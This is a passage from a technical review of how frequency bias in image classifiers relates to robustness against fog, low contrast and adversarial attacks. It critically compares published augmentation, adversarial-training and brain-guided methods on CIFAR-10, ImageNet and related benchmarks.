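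The network therefore became more robust to low-frequency waves and less robust to fog. Both can happen because a spectrum leaves out phase, so it does not show how the added waves relate to the picture. The waves of fog noise have independent random strengths and signs, so they form blotches unrelated to the picture, as likely to darken a region as to lighten it. Fog, by contrast, adds a haze and weakens the picture.

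Noise with the same spectrum as a corruption can affect an image very differently, as the contrast corruption shows. If 30% of the contrast remains, a wave of strength $a$ shrinks to $0.3a$, a change of $0.7a$. Noise with the same spectrum as that change adds an unrelated wave of typical strength $0.7a$. Because the energies of unrelated waves add on average, the result has a typical strength of $\sqrt{1+0.49}\,a$, or about $1.2a$. Training on this noise therefore uses images with unusually strong low frequencies, even though the corruption weakens them. It may also make the network rely more on fine detail than on broad shading, which would hurt its performance in fog because fog fades fine detail too.

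Yin and colleagues instead attribute the result to the low frequencies of photographs being harder for a network to ignore than the high ones. If so, training on low-frequency noise would do more harm than training on high-frequency noise. This difference does not explain why the heat map improved while accuracy in fog fell, which must depend on some difference between fog and the noise.

A reviewer of Yin and colleagues' paper asked whether fog noise was a good model of fog. In a reply published by the NeurIPS conference, Yin and colleagues said they meant the experiment to demonstrate an asymmetry in augmentation. The experiment does show that matching the average spectrum of a corruption is not enough to protect against it, but it provides little evidence about training on other kinds of low-frequency changes.

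### Adversarial training within a frequency band

Maiya and colleagues trained each network on adversarial perturbations restricted to one of four frequency bands, which together cover the whole spectrum. At each step of PGD, they split the gradient into cosine waves, deleted those outside the band, recombined the rest and took the sign of the result at each pixel. On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, each network performed well against PGD attacks in the band it had trained on, including the lowest.

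They then trained 64 networks per dataset, one for each cosine frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. The networks again did well at their own training frequency, including those trained at low frequencies. Networks trained at middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while those trained at low frequencies withstood them over a narrower range.

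In both Yin and colleagues' experiment and Maiya and colleagues' experiment, low-frequency training protected against low-frequency perturbations similar to those used in training. Maiya and colleagues present their result as a correction to Yin and colleagues, who they say claimed that such training does not make a network robust at low frequencies. But the heat map of Yin and colleagues' network trained on fog noise had improved at low frequencies, and only its accuracy on the fog corruption had fallen.

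The results are compatible because robustness to one perturbation set does not imply robustness to another. Severe fog changes a CIFAR-10 image far more than Maiya and colleagues' budget of 8/255 allows, and an attack within that budget leaves the image's contrast almost intact. Maiya and colleagues did not test their networks on fog, so their results do not show whether low-frequency adversarial training would help against it.

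### Weighting low and high frequencies

A network can also train on perturbations at all frequencies, with more weight on some than on others. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and gave them step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/3 and ε/4. They trained one network with the largest steps at low frequencies and another with the largest steps at high frequencies. The first network behaved much like one with standard adversarial training and was more robust than the second. The second had better clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

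They then reduced the choice to a single weight λ between 0 and 1. Let $\nabla_x L_{\text{low}}$ and $\nabla_x L_{\text{high}}$ be the loss gradient restricted to the lower and upper halves of the spectrum, and let α be the step size. Each PGD step in training is

$$\lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}}).$$

If the two signs agree at a pixel, it moves by α for any λ. If they disagree, it moves by $|2\lambda-1|\,\alpha$ in the direction with the larger weight. At λ = 0.5, pixels where the signs disagree do not move. At λ = 0.9, they move by 0.8α in the low-frequency direction, so the high frequencies have almost no influence on the perturbation.

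Maiya and colleagues trained ten networks with different values of λ. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a higher λ generally increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy, but robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. Their explanation is that such a large λ neglects the lower part of the "high" half, which still matters for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as λ increased, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable at high frequencies too.

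The best weight λ therefore depends on which frequencies a dataset's networks are vulnerable to. On the two larger datasets, an engineer can use λ to choose how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness, but cannot avoid the trade-off. Robustness here means accuracy under small adversarial changes, so a high λ is not known to help on foggy images.

### AutoAugment and training on other corruptions

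Training on one kind of noise can make a classifier less accurate on other corruptions. Yin and colleagues therefore also tried a more varied mixture, using AutoAugment, a learned policy for applying image transformations during training that is tuned for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because both appear in the benchmarks.

On CIFAR-10-C, AutoAugment raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% in fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% under reduced contrast. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 86.1%, and the mCE fell from 100 to 64. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 96.9%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.3% in fog and from 44.5% to 56.6% at low contrast. Training can therefore improve accuracy on corruptions in general without reducing it in fog or at low contrast.

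The contrast result is a less independent test than it seems. AugMix, a later method that takes its transformations from AutoAugment, uses autocontrast and equalize, which both change the spread of an image's brightness values. If these operations stayed in the policy, the network was still trained on images with altered contrast. AutoAugment also protected much less against noise than Gaussian augmentation did, with 78.3% accuracy on shot noise compared with 92.3%. On pixelation, it did slightly worse than natural training, with 70.7% compared with 73.2%.

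Yin and colleagues caution that the AutoAugment network is not strictly more robust than the naturally trained one, since its heat map shows more errors at some frequencies, which they do not list. On ImageNet, these are unlikely to include the lowest frequencies, because AutoAugment's map has the largest area of low error around the centre of all the maps they compare.

Another of their experiments tested variety more directly by training CIFAR-10 networks on twelve corruptions at a given severity and testing them on a thirteenth. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% with natural training to 93.4%, and accuracy on contrast rose from 82.3% to 90.2%. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although the training set included both contrast and brightness changes. Training on similar corruptions, such as speckle noise, helped with shot noise. Fog evidently has no such close match among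 the other corruptions, even those with similar spectra.

### Combining models with different frequency biases

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) had more success by altering contrast. They took a network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of an image, and trained it briefly on images with altered contrast. On ImageNet-100, this reduced errors on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise, but increased them on blur. The average error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 39.1%, while clean error stayed at 11.8%.

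Contrast changes are a low-frequency perturbation, but unlike fog noise, they weaken the image without adding unrelated waves. Fog also weakens the image, which may be why some of the benefit carried over. Together with the fog-noise result, this suggests that a training perturbation's structure matters at least as much as its spectrum.

Saikia and colleagues used the contrast-trained network as a low-frequency expert and paired it with a high-frequency expert. They trained the second network on Gaussian noise and blur, and penalized the total variation of each feature map in its first convolutional layer. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent values, so the penalty discourages erratic responses to fine detail. The high-frequency expert alone reduced the average corruption error on ImageNet-100 to 31.5%, but its clean error rose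 to 16.0%. Averaging the two experts' predicted probabilities gave a corruption error of 25.9% and a clean error of 11.7%.

Most of this gain comes from the total-variation penalty rather than from using specialist networks. Two similar networks, each trained on noise, blur and contrast together, had an average error of 29.0% on corrupted images. Splitting the same augmentations between two specialists lowered the error to 28.4%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 25.9%. The specialists had slightly higher error on clean images than the two similar networks.

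On the full ImageNet, Saikia and colleagues added DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights. The fog and contrast scores below are errors relative to AlexNet's, as in the mCE, while clean error is in per cent.

| ResNet-50 networks tested by Saikia and colleagues | Clean error | Fog | Contrast | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 66 | 71 | 76.7 |
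| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 118 | 111 | 94.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 54 | 48 | 53.6 |
| Two such networks, averaged | 24.0 | 53 | 46 | 51.9 |
| High- and low-frequency experts | 22.7 | 53 | 35 | 47.9 |

The experts improve greatly on contrast, which they were trained on, but do no better in fog than two similar networks. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) object in *HybridAugment++* that training on noise, blur and contrast violates the benchmark's assumption that the test corruptions are unseen. This objection applies to the contrast score and much of the mCE, but not to the fog score. Nearly all of the improvement in fog over standard training comes from the varied augmentation that the experts share with the other two networks.

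Saikia and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs of traffic in real bad weather. After further training on road scenes in clear weather, the experts misclassified 17.7% of objects in fog, compared with 19.0% for two similar networks and 26.3% for standard augmentation. The experts' advantage over the similar pair is small, but it was measured in real fog rather than the benchmark's simulated fog.

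### Adding single waves to AugMix

The reviewer who doubted fog noise also complained that AutoAugment did not follow from the Fourier analysis, and expected an augmentation designed in the Fourier domain. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) provides one by adding single waves to the set of transformations that AugMix can choose from. The waves have random directions, phases and strengths, with norms of up to 2. Soklaski et al. drew the frequencies evenly from low to high, because drawing evenly from all possible waves would have favoured high frequencies.

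AugMix with waves made fewer errors than basic training or AugMix alone when the test images contained a single added wave. At a norm of 2, the CIFAR-10 error averaged over all waves was 46% for basic training, 28% for AugMix and 9% for AugMix with waves. On the most damaging wave, the three errors were 88%, 83% and 15%. At a norm of 4, twice the largest used in training, the error on the most damaging wave was 44% for AugMix with waves and 90% for each of the other two. All test waves had a phase left out of training.

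Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% with AugMix to 9.9%, while clean error hardly changed. But on the most severe CIFAR-100-C corruptions, the network was less accurate on contrast and impulse noise than with AugMix, although Soklaski and colleagues conclude that there was no loss of robustness. The heat map had improved at all frequencies, including low ones, so the lower accuracy on contrast repeats the pattern of the fog-noise experiment on a different corruption. Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether robustness to single waves reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those waves, but their results for contrast suggest that it does not.

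### Exchanging frequencies between images

HybridAugment, the simpler of the two methods that Yucel and colleagues propose, combines the low frequencies of one training image with the high frequencies of another:

$$x_{\text{new}}=B(x_i)+\bigl(x_j-B(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here $B$ is a Gaussian blur, and the new image takes the label of $x_i$, the source of the low frequencies. The fine detail no longer matches the label, so the network learns to rely less on fine detail. The blur is very mild, and with the usual settings the finest horizontal or vertical stripes keep 57% of their strength in the "low-frequency" part.

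HybridAugment++ also disturbs the low-frequency part. It keeps the phases of the blurred image's waves but replaces their magnitudes with those of another image. An earlier method, APR, does the same to the whole, unblurred image. Both methods can mix either two different images or two transformed copies of one image.

This should help with contrast, because reducing contrast weakens the waves but leaves every phase unchanged. A network that can recognise a picture from its phases, even with the wrong magnitudes, should be less affected by the change. Fog also fades the picture, but it adds waves with their own phases, and the argument doesn't cover those.

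The next table uses the same scale as the last one. The final column gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255 when Yucel and colleagues report it. None of the networks in the table had adversarial training.

| ResNet-50 networks tested by Yucel and colleagues | Clean error | Fog | Contrast | mCE | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 75 | 79 | 80.6 | 51.0 |
| APR | 24.4 | 51 | 61 | 68.9 | 54.2 |
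| HybridAugment | 23.2 | 65 | 69 | 71.2 | – |
| HybridAugment++, pairs only | 23.5 | 59 | 64 | 69.7 | – |
| HybridAugment++ | 23.7 | 58 | 63 | 67.3 | 56.4 |
| HybridAugment++, stronger blur | 25.5 | 63 | 68 | 65.8 | – |

Scores from the two tables are not directly comparable. The two standard networks have the same clean error but fog scores of 66 and 75.

In Yucel and colleagues' results, exchanging magnitudes clearly helps in fog and at low contrast. HybridAugment++ beats HybridAugment on both, and APR does better still. The pairs-only version omits all the single-image transformations, which include autocontrast and equalize, and still does nearly as well as the full method. The gain at low contrast therefore does not depend on training with such operations.

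The usual trade-off returns with a stronger blur. It moves more of the label information to low frequencies and improves the mCE from 67.3 to 65.8, but it worsens results on fog and contrast by five points each and raises clean error. Yucel and colleagues correctly say that the stronger blur makes the network more robust on average, but they leave out the loss of robustness at low frequencies.

### Worst-case robustness

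The published tests show only that AutoAugment and the combined experts improve accuracy on corrupted images. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Saikia and colleagues tested these networks against adversarial attacks. Soklaski and colleagues searched for the worst single wave, but single waves are a much smaller set of perturbations than PGD can choose from. The evidence for band-restricted and λ-weighted training concerns attacks, not corruptions.

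Only Yucel and colleagues tested their methods on both fog and standard adversarial attacks. For CIFAR-10, they combined the augmentations with FGSM training, which finds each perturbation in a single gradient step. Adversarial training alone gave 83.3% accuracy on clean images and 43.2% under AutoAttack. Adding the full version of HybridAugment++ raised accuracy under attack to 46.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 82.8%. Adding APR raised both, to 45.4% under attack and 84.4% on clean images. The pairs-only version of HybridAugment, which only exchanges fine detail between images, lowered accuracy under attack to 42.1%. HybridAugment++ can add a little worst-case robustness, but most of that robustness comes from adversarial training.

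In tests of the same networks on ImageNet, HybridAugment++ did better than standard training against both corruptions and attacks. This is limited evidence of worst-case robustness, because the attack budget of 1/255 is a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, and Yucel and colleagues say that a larger budget would require adversarial training. An accuracy of 51% is also surprisingly high for an undefended network under AutoAttack, even at this budget, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

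On CIFAR-10, Yucel and colleagues combined their augmentations with adversarial training in the networks that reached 46% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they tested corruptions only on networks without adversarial training. Adversarial training is the step that lowers accuracy in fog, and they give no fog or contrast results for the combination.

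## Does reliance on low frequencies cause adversarial robustness?

Adversarially trained networks rely mainly on low frequencies, at least on CIFAR-10. It does not follow that making a network rely on low frequencies makes it robust, or that a network can become robust only by giving up high frequencies. Filtering the test images can show which frequencies robust networks use, but to test these two causal claims, researchers have to change which frequencies a network uses and then attack it.

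### Robust networks on filtered images

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images. When the filter kept frequencies up to about 8 cycles per image in each direction, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 50.7%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only from 80.6% to 77.4%. Filtering the attacked images raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so nearly all the damage from the perturbations must have come from frequencies the filter kept.

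In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, the same four researchers extended the test to CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They also trained a third kind of network only on low-pass filtered images, which kept the lower half of the frequencies in each direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows accuracy on unfiltered images under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255.

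| Dataset and training | Unfiltered | Lower half kept | Lowest quarter kept | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.4 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, low-pass images | 92.0 | 91.5 | 45.3 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 82.0 | 78.6 | 57.8 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 75.0 | 45.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, low-pass images | 67.9 | 68.9 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.9 | 27.8 |
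| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 60.5 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet, low-pass images | 55.8 | 56.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet, adversarial | 46.6 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 23.3 |

When the upper half of the frequencies is removed, adversarially trained networks keep 96% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100, but only 69% on TinyImageNet. The ordinary TinyImageNet network keeps just 30%, but the robust one still loses 14 points of accuracy, so it uses a good deal of fine detail. On the ImageNet subset in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, the two kinds of network hardly differed. Robust networks therefore rely more on low frequencies than ordinary ones do on small images, and the difference shrinks on larger images.

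Studies of the networks' internal responses provide similar evidence. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) used small striped patches at ten frequencies to test which frequencies networks' artificial neurons preferred. The preferences in robust networks were closer to those of neurons in macaque monkeys' V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than the preferences in non-robust networks were. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) found that a ResNet-18's internal features had less high-frequency content after adversarial training.

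Huang and colleagues also attribute the low clean accuracy of robust networks to their neglect of high frequencies. Their evidence is that the robust network scores about the same on clean images as the ordinary network does on images filtered at about 10 cycles. The results for the network trained on low-pass images contradict this explanation. That network was trained without fine detail, and including fine detail in the test images barely improves its accuracy, yet it classifies 92.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, ten points more than the adversarially trained network. Most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 must have another cause, perhaps the loss of useful but faint patterns at low frequencies.

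### Low-frequency reliance without robustness

The network trained on low-pass images is also a direct test of whether relying on low frequencies makes a network robust. Restoring the high frequencies changes its accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so it relies almost entirely on low frequencies. Yet its accuracy under attack is 0.05% on CIFAR-10 and zero on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the adversarial perturbations lie mostly within the square of frequencies that the training filter kept, so the network is vulnerable to changes in the same frequencies it relies on.

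This differs from the two-frequency model, where a classifier that ignored the high frequency was robust because the remaining signal was much larger than the adversary's budget. The low-frequency half of a real image also contains many weak signals. If contrast falls in inverse proportion to frequency, an adversary with a budget of 8/255 can fully cancel a typical wave above about two cycles in a CIFAR-10 image. The training filter kept waves of up to about eight cycles, so it removed the weakest signals but left many that an adversary could cancel.

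Adversarial training also changes how a network uses the low frequencies. With only the lowest quarter of them available, the robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 45.3% for the network trained on low-pass images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* attributes the difference to shape, since the outlines of objects survive both blurring and small perturbations better than textures do. It supports this with example pictures and earlier work on shape and texture, but does not test shape recognition directly.

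Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed a network's frequency bias without filtering any images. They worked with the Fourier transform of the Jacobian, which in their paper is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For one row of frequencies with magnitudes $M_1$ (the lowest) to $M_l$ (the highest), they define the low-frequency bias as

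$$B=\prod_{i=1}^{l}M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. With three frequencies, the exponents are 1, 0 and −1, and $B$ is simply $M_1/M_3$. Chan and colleagues add up this measure over all rows and columns of the spectrum and include a term in the training loss that rewards a high total.

Because the exponents sum to zero, multiplying all the magnitudes by the same number leaves $B$ unchanged. The term can shift a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies, but it does not directly reduce its overall sensitivity. Higher overall sensitivity helps an adversary, because a small change can raise the loss more when the gradient is larger.

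The next table gives Chan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The high-frequency term is the same term with its sign reversed.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1 | 0 | 48.7 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| Standard, low-frequency term | 93.1 | 0 | 54.3 | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| FGSM | 84.8 | 0.01 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 44.1 |
| FGSM, high-frequency term | 83.2 | – | 62.9 | 67.2 | 50.9 |
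| FGSM, low-frequency term | 79.9 | 46.3 | 76.6 | 56.6 | 42.0 |
| PGD | 79.3 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 41.2 |

The low-frequency term on its own improves noise tolerance but gives no adversarial robustness. The same was true on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where accuracy under attack stayed below 0.2%.

Adding the low-frequency term to FGSM training raises accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to 46.3%. The term probably does this by keeping single-step training from breaking down, in which case the robustness comes from the adversarial examples rather than the low-frequency bias. Without the term, the FGSM network classified 85% of images correctly under the single-step attack it had trained on and almost none under a longer one. GradAlign, a penalty that aligns the gradients at neighbouring points and has no frequency component, fixed this failure equally well and reached 47.0%. The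 low-frequency term is also less reliable. On SVHN it reached only 19.6%, with large differences between runs, while GradAlign reached 46.6%.

The results on fog and contrast fit the frequency account better. Pushing the FGSM network towards high frequencies improved accuracy on both, and pushing it towards low frequencies reduced it. These results are still not conclusive, because the accuracy of the FGSM networks in fog varied by about four points between runs, and because the low-frequency term also made adversarial training succeed, and successful adversarial training lowers accuracy in fog anyway.

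### The human channel

Training a network on neural data so that it resembles a brain can make it more robust, even without adversarial examples. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that this works partly because the networks learn a bias toward low frequencies from the neural data. According to Shao and colleagues, the same paper also found that imposing such a bias, for example with a fixed low-pass layer in front of the network, can improve robustness. But Shao and colleagues point out that a filter layer also alters the gradients that an attack follows, so it may weaken the attack without making the network more robust.

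In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found that people recognise objects mainly through a band of frequencies one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. For images of the usual ImageNet size, Shao and colleagues place this "human channel" at 28 to 56 cycles per image, which is finer than anything a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image can contain. Noise within the band severely impairs human recognition, but noise outside it has little effect, even at the lowest frequencies. Ordinary networks rely on a broader range, which varies between networks. Networks that concentrate more on the human channel tend to be more adversarially robust.

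This finding makes the earlier evidence for low frequencies harder to interpret. A Gaussian blur weakens frequencies gradually and leaves part of the human channel intact, so any robustness gained by blurring images might have come from the middle of the spectrum.

### Frequency use in brain-guided networks

Shao and colleagues tested both explanations on networks trained with neural guidance. This method trains a network to classify images while also training its last layer before the output to respond to them as a human brain area does, based on fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. They trained seven ResNet-18 networks, each guided by a different area of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition, from V1 up to the temporal-occipital area (TO). Guidance from later areas produced more robust networks. For comparison, one network had no guidance,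 another was guided by random signals, and two were guided by real brain responses matched to the wrong pictures.

All the networks classified images from 50 ImageNet classes. Shao and colleagues attacked them with PGD at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255 and used the area under the resulting accuracy curve as a robustness score. They then computed the spectrum of successful perturbations at 4/255. For each frequency band, they compared the change in the band's share of the perturbation energy with the change in the robustness score, both relative to the unguided network.

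The rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and 0.98 for the human channel. It was −0.81 for the highest octave, from 56 to 112 cycles, and −0.67 for the octave from 7 to 14 cycles. The negative correlation at 7 to 14 cycles is hard to explain if lower frequencies are simply better, because those frequencies capture quite coarse structure in an ImageNet picture.

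The correlation of 0.98 comes from only ten networks, seven of which differ mainly in the brain area they followed, so anything that changes steadily along the ventral stream would correlate with robustness. The shares in each spectrum also add up to 100%, so a rise in one band forces a fall in another. These results are a good reason to test by intervention whether the low frequencies or the human channel cause robustness, but they cannot show that either one does.

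### Imposing a frequency bias

For the intervention, Shao and colleagues changed the training images by phase scrambling. Scrambling keeps each wave's strength but replaces its phase. If $\phi$ is the original phase, $\phi_r$ a random one and $M$ a number between 0 and 1 for each frequency, the new phase is the angle of

$$M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}.$$

The wave stays in place where $M$ is 1, and its stripes move to a random position where $M$ is 0. The waves outside the chosen band keep their strength but no longer line up to form an object, so a network that relies on them will make mistakes in training. A filter only removes these waves, so the network doesn't learn to ignore them when they reappear in normal images. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments with filters, the shifts in frequency use were less precise and robustness did not improve.

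They scrambled either 30% or 50% of the training images and trained five networks from scratch for each condition, with no brain data. One condition preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two others preserved a wider low-frequency range that was modelled on Gaussian blurs and overlapped with the human channel. A fourth preserved only the human channel. All the test images were normal.

Networks biased towards low frequencies were about as robust as the baseline or slightly more so. Those biased towards the human channel were clearly less robust, and the stronger bias reduced robustness more. In another condition, each scrambled image preserved either the lowest frequencies or the human channel. The resulting networks used both bands more, as the brain-guided networks do, but were also less robust than the baseline. The near-perfect correlation with the human channel therefore does not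 reflect a causal effect that this kind of intervention can produce.

The mask in the human-channel condition may have been centred below the human channel. Its formula puts the centre at 4.5 octaves, which is about 23 cycles per image if the scale starts at one cycle, while the human channel is centred near 40. Shao and colleagues report that the perturbation spectra did show greater use of the intended band, so the printed number may be an error or may refer to another scale. If the mask was centred at 23 cycles, the harm would apply to a somewhat lower band than the one Subramanian and colleagues identified.

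The size of the low-frequency effect is also uncertain. Shao and colleagues describe some of the low-frequency networks as slightly more robust than the baseline in their results section, but in their methods section they describe the robustness of all the frequency-biased networks as "comparable to or lower than" the baseline's. The clearest comparison is in the supplement, where they retrained the two best low-frequency conditions from pretrained weights, using nearly the same procedure as for the brain-guided networks. The network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the brain-guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. A network trained with a mixture of blur-like masks shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area (LO), a late area of the ventral stream.

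A low-frequency bias can produce some robustness, in one case as much as guidance from a late brain area. But the brain-guided networks were at least as robust with a much smaller shift toward low frequencies, which suggests that the bias is not the main mechanism. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that robustness grows roughly in proportion to the shift. If a small shift already gives most of the available benefit, we would not expect a shift four times as large to add much.

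Shao and colleagues also scrambled only one band at a time. Scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced robustness more than scrambling the human channel did. Low-frequency information therefore seems to contribute to robustness, even though an extra preference for it adds little. Part of the loss in each case may have come from the networks using other bands instead, including fragile high frequencies.

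Finally, Shao and colleagues compared how the networks and one person's brain represent 1,000 photographs, by checking whether pictures that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. Most of the frequency-biased networks were no more brain-like than the baseline. They conclude that the frequency shift in brain-guided networks is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like representations, and suspect that the robustness comes from how these representations separate categories. Earlier work supports this view, since giving networks only the coarse geometry of human representations reproduced the pattern of robustness gains.

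### Adding or removing high frequencies in adversarial training

Bu and colleagues report improvements from pushing adversarially trained networks further towards low frequencies. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) also reports improvements, but from bringing high frequencies back. If robustness required giving up high frequencies, the first change should help and the second should hurt.

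Bu and colleagues add a small module after each stage of a network. It splits the internal features $x$ into a low-pass filtered part $\hat x$ and the remainder, and recombines them as

$$\alpha\,\hat x+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat x).$$

The network learns $\alpha$ for each channel, but only between 0.5 and 1, so it never weights the high frequencies more than the low ones. Zhang and colleagues insert one module after the first convolutional layer. It uses a high-pass filter to find where the features contain fine detail, passes those features through a three-layer network to extract useful information, and adds the result back. An extra loss term trains the network to use these features.

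Both groups trained their networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent, with standard PGD training alone and with each group's module added. WRN is a Wide ResNet, and Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and network | Bu and colleagues, before | After (more low) | Zhang and colleagues, before | After (more high) |
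|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 54.7 | 57.6 |

The gains range from 0.4 to 2.9 points, and results from the two laboratories differ by as much. On Imagenette, Bu and colleagues' baseline network was more robust than Zhang and colleagues' network with their method added. When Zhang and colleagues tested Bu and colleagues' module on CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, they got 52.9%, a point more than Bu and colleagues reported. The table therefore can't show which method is better, but it shows that opposite interventions on frequency can both accompany a small gain.

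One reason may be that most of the gain comes from something other than frequency. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, Bu and colleagues' module halves all the features, so it favours no frequency. In their ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-10, this setting gave 53.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 54.8% for learned weights. These tests appear to use TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, since the figures match the TRADES results elsewhere in the paper. TRADES without the module gave 52.5%, so more than half of the improvement appears without any preference for low frequencies. Even an $\alpha$ of 0.1, which weights high frequencies nine times as heavily as low ones, gave 53.2%.

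Zhang and colleagues' method also restores high frequencies less than its description suggests. The extra loss term pushes the ratio of attention on high-frequency features to attention on the rest toward 0.1, so low frequencies still dominate. The module multiplies the features by an attention map instead of filtering them, so its "high-frequency" features can also contain coarse structure. It also adds layers to the network, which might improve robustness regardless of which frequencies they process.

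Another test by Bu and colleagues does support a mild trade-off. Lowering their filter's cut-off in two steps raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.6% to 80.3%. Within adversarial training, then, removing some fine detail can slightly increase robustness. But the test doesn't show that robustness requires removing it, and Zhang and colleagues' Wide ResNet became more robust on CIFAR-10 while its clean accuracy rose from 85.2% to 85.9%.

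The penalty that gives Huang and colleagues' *Frequency Regularization* its name has little to do with image frequencies, although it is sometimes counted as further evidence. It penalises the difference between the Fourier transforms of the network's class scores for a clean image and its attacked version. The ten scores for CIFAR-10 have no spatial order, so their "frequencies" do not correspond to fine or coarse detail in the image. The penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 55.0% to 59.5%, but this does not show that the network benefits from any particular part of the image's spectrum.

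### Biologically inspired networks in fog

In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) looked for networks that are robust to attacks without the usual weakness to fog and low contrast. They compared four designs, none of them trained on adversarial examples. Retina samples the image more finely at a point of focus than at the edges. CNNF uses feedback connections to reconstruct its earlier features and corrects itself over several rounds. MiceV1 learns to match recordings from the visual cortex of mice. VOneNet begins with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1) and adds random noise.

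The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of each design and of its base network with ordinary training and with adversarial training at ε = 4/255. VOneNet's results are for ImageNet and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Design | Fog, ordinary | Fog, adversarial | Fog, design | Contrast, ordinary | Contrast, adversarial | Contrast, design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 81.4 | 60.0 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 68.1 |
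| CNNF | 80.1 | 62.3 | 89.5 | 59.9 | 47.4 | 90.1 |
| MiceV1 | 88.3 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 62.1 |
| VOneNet | 43.4 | 7.0 | 30.4 | 36.0 | 8.4 | 27.5 |

All four do better on fog and contrast than their adversarially trained counterparts. Machiraju and colleagues describe the four models' performance as excellent, but only CNNF clearly improves on ordinary training. MiceV1 and VOneNet do considerably worse than their ordinary counterparts, so they have a milder form of the weakness that adversarial training produces.

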